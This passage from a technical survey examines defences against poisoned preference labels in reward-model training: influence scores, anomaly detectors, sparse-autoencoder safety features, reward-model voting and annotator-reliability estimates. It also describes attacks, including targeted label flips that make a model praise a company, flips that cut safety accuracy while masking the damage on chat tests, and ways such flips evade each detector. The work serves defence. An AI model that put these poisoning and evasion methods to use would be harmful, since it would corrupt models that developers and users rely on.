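Correcting labels automatically is riskier. In the poisoned length data, Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels with the highest scores, one and a half times the number they had flipped to poison it. After retraining, the model's accuracy on the trusted pairs rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a model trained on the original labels. But the correction went too far and taught the model to prefer short answers. On pairs where the longer answer was better, its accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%,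 below the original-label model's 41.8%.

The gain is also partly circular, because the same trusted pairs were used to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the improvement. Across both groups of test pairs combined, the model trained on the original labels was right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. These accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about whether relabelling would improve a good reward model.

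### What the trusted set has to cover

The trusted set can be small, since about 50 pairs were enough for the length test and 100 for the flattery test, and more pairs barely improved the ranking. Its content matters much more than its size. When Min and colleagues took the trusted pairs for the length test from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts are more varied and come from real ChatGPT users, and its answers come from a newer model.

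With trusted pairs in which the longer answer was better, the AUC was 0.202, meaning the method ranked a flipped pair as less suspect than an unflipped one about 80% of the time. Flips towards longer answers help the reward model on pairs where the longer answer is better, so the most harmful flips looked like some of the most useful data. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the general problem that influence scores rely on the trusted set as a perfect guide to quality and may overfit to it.

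An attacker's target may be unrelated to the trusted set. Suppose the features of an answer are accuracy, politeness and praise for one company. The trusted answers differ in accuracy and politeness but never mention the company, so their gradient might be (−0.4, −0.2, 0). The attacker picks a pair of equally accurate and polite answers and flips the label so that the one praising the company is preferred. The gradient for this pair might be (0, 0, −0.5). The dot product of the two gradients is zero, so the influence is also zero if we ignore H, however strongly the flip trains the model to praise the company.

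In a real network, features overlap, so the score would rarely be exactly zero, but it could easily go unnoticed among 15,000 others. A trigger causes the same problem if no trusted prompt contains it.

A defender can write trusted sets for several plausible targets and score the data against each, which takes little compute once the gradients are stored. The method is most promising after someone has noticed the unwanted behaviour. A developer who sees a model repeatedly praising the company can write 50 pairs in which the neutral answer is preferred, then look for the training pairs that push the model away from those preferences.

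There is less evidence about which version of influence to use. In a test on one small dataset, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found influence functions promising for filtering noisy preference data. Gradient similarity, a simpler measure that omits the Hessian H, was better than full influence functions at finding helpful pairs but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

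### Anomaly scores on an attacker's pairs

Min and colleagues flipped labels by a fixed rule to imitate careless annotators. Pairs that an attacker chooses for their effect may be harder to detect. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested anomaly scores on poisoned preference pairs from an attack on reward models for image generators. The detectors included Mahalanobis distance, isolation forest and two scores based on the reward model. One flags pairs whose winner gets a low reward, and the other flags pairs whose winner scores barely above the loser or below it.

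| Reward-based score | AUC | Poisoned pairs caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward for the winner | 0.657 | 8.6% |
| Small or negative gap | 0.670 | 4.5% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 5% |

The score with the higher AUC caught fewer poisoned pairs than random guessing would. As in the audits of image labels, AUC measures the whole ranking, and the poisoned pairs here ranked somewhat above average for suspicion but rarely near the top. If 500 of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, the other score, which caught more, would flag 43 of them along with 475 clean pairs.

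These results are for images, but they fit the failures on text. Pathmanathan and colleagues' high-loss filter and the loss filter that Wu and colleagues tested also flag labels to which the reward model assigns low probability, and neither worked well against flips chosen by an attacker.

### Features inside the reward model

A defender can also examine what the reward model responds to in each answer, instead of comparing gradients. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This one uses up to 64 of its 16,384 features at once. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as discriminatory content.

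They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers and found the features whose activity differed most between winners and losers. GPT-4o rated how closely each was related to safety, and they kept the 32 features with the top rating. An answer's safety level is the total activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe ones, divided by its length in tokens. The score of a pair is

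score = safety level of the winner − safety level of the loser

A low score suggests that the label is wrong or that the pair teaches little about safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised accuracy on a safety test from 92.3% to 94.2% for a 1-billion-parameter reward model, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%, so choosing pairs by score had a small benefit. Removing more low-scoring pairs did not raise accuracy further.

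Shi and colleagues also used the score for an attack. Flipping the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, about 510 pairs, cut the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. Flipping 5% cut safety accuracy to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%, so testing only chat would make the poisoned model look better.

In principle, the same score should expose this attack. Flipping a label swaps the winner and loser, which reverses the sign of the score. The pairs at the top of the list would drop to the bottom, where the cleaning step would delete them. This assumes that a reward model trained on the poisoned labels still has roughly the same features. The main experiments don't test this because they clean only the original data. The 32 features also cover only safety, so flips that promote a product would probably go undetected.

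### Agreement among reward models

A developer can also check each label against the scores of several reward models. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The best method used six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them gave a higher score to the answer labeled worse. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model, not used in the cleaning, gave the language model trained on the remaining pairs.

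| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Eight models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Six public models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six public models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs worked better than flipping their labels, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the six models had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, and that some labels were correct. Flipping leaves the poor prompts in the data and makes the correct labels wrong.

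Yeh and Li point out that they can't calculate how many wrong labels each method found or how many good ones it removed, because nobody knows the correct labels. A better final model is also weak evidence that a method would catch an attack, since a few hundred targeted label flips might hardly affect the model's average score.

Against an attack, public models have a clear advantage over the eight trained on the suspect data, because they haven't learned the attacker's preference unless they trained on the same poisoned dataset. The eight would probably all learn it and agree with the flipped labels, since they differ only in their random seeds and Wu and colleagues' attack chooses flips that work across seeds. But public models can expose a flipped label only if they favor one of the answers. If two answers are equally good and recommend different brands, the six public models may well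 split evenly, whichever answer the label favors.

Some methods check for suspect labels during training. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that select data for each other, and gained up to 9.94 points on a reward-model benchmark when 40% of the labels were noisy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats corrupted labels as rare outliers that the reward model needn't fit. Both methods suit scattered errors, but when flipped labels all promote one target, a model may learn them as a pattern instead of rejecting them as outliers.

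### Agreement among annotators

If several people label each pair and the developer knows who they are, their disagreements show how reliable each of them is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply an idea that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Each annotator gets a table of probabilities for how often they answer "A", "tie" or "B" when the true preference is each of these. Nobody knows the true preferences, so a program estimates both together:

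1. Use the current tables to calculate how probable each true preference is for every pair, given the labels it received.
2. Use those probabilities to update each annotator's table.
3. Repeat until the results stop changing.

For example, suppose that ties are impossible and that A and B are equally likely to be better. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. A majority vote would choose A, but the odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so A has only a 20% chance of being better.

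On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the average reliability was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties and left them out of training, whereas an unweighted vote classed 12% as ties. It also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. With DPO, Llama 3 8B then beat a reference model on 46.6% of a set of hard prompts, up from 43.7%.

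Huang and colleagues studied ordinary disagreement between annotators and planted no malicious labels. An annotator who answers dishonestly on every pair would probably stand out, but a targeted attacker has no reason to do that. Someone who flips 5% of their labels can lower their agreement rate by at most 5 points, say from 65% to 60%, which is well within the normal range. If their other labels are careful, the method may even give their flips extra weight. And if most of the people who label a pair are working together, the method will tend to treat their answer as correct.

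Wu and colleagues warn that attackers could also create fake accounts or take over real ones. This would make reliability scores harder to use, because they need many labels from each person. Most of the annotators who scored below 0.4 on MultiPref had labelled very few pairs, so a low score on a new account is hard to interpret.

Comparing annotators on one topic at a time would be a more sensitive test than comparing their overall reliability. For example, an annotator might label 40 pairs in which one answer mentions a certain product, and prefer that answer 36 times, while other people who labelled the same pairs prefer it about half the time. The annotator's overall reliability might look normal, but this difference is too large to be chance. It could still reflect an honest opinion, and a developer who searched thousands of topics would find some differences like this by chance. Huang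 and colleagues do not break reliability down by topic.

Many developers don't have the records these methods need. HelpSteer2 was released without annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in its list of labels as one person. This improved training slightly but couldn't identify a dishonest annotator. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of its data collection, in which the company banned a few people for very poor work but otherwise did not filter annotators by how often they agreed.
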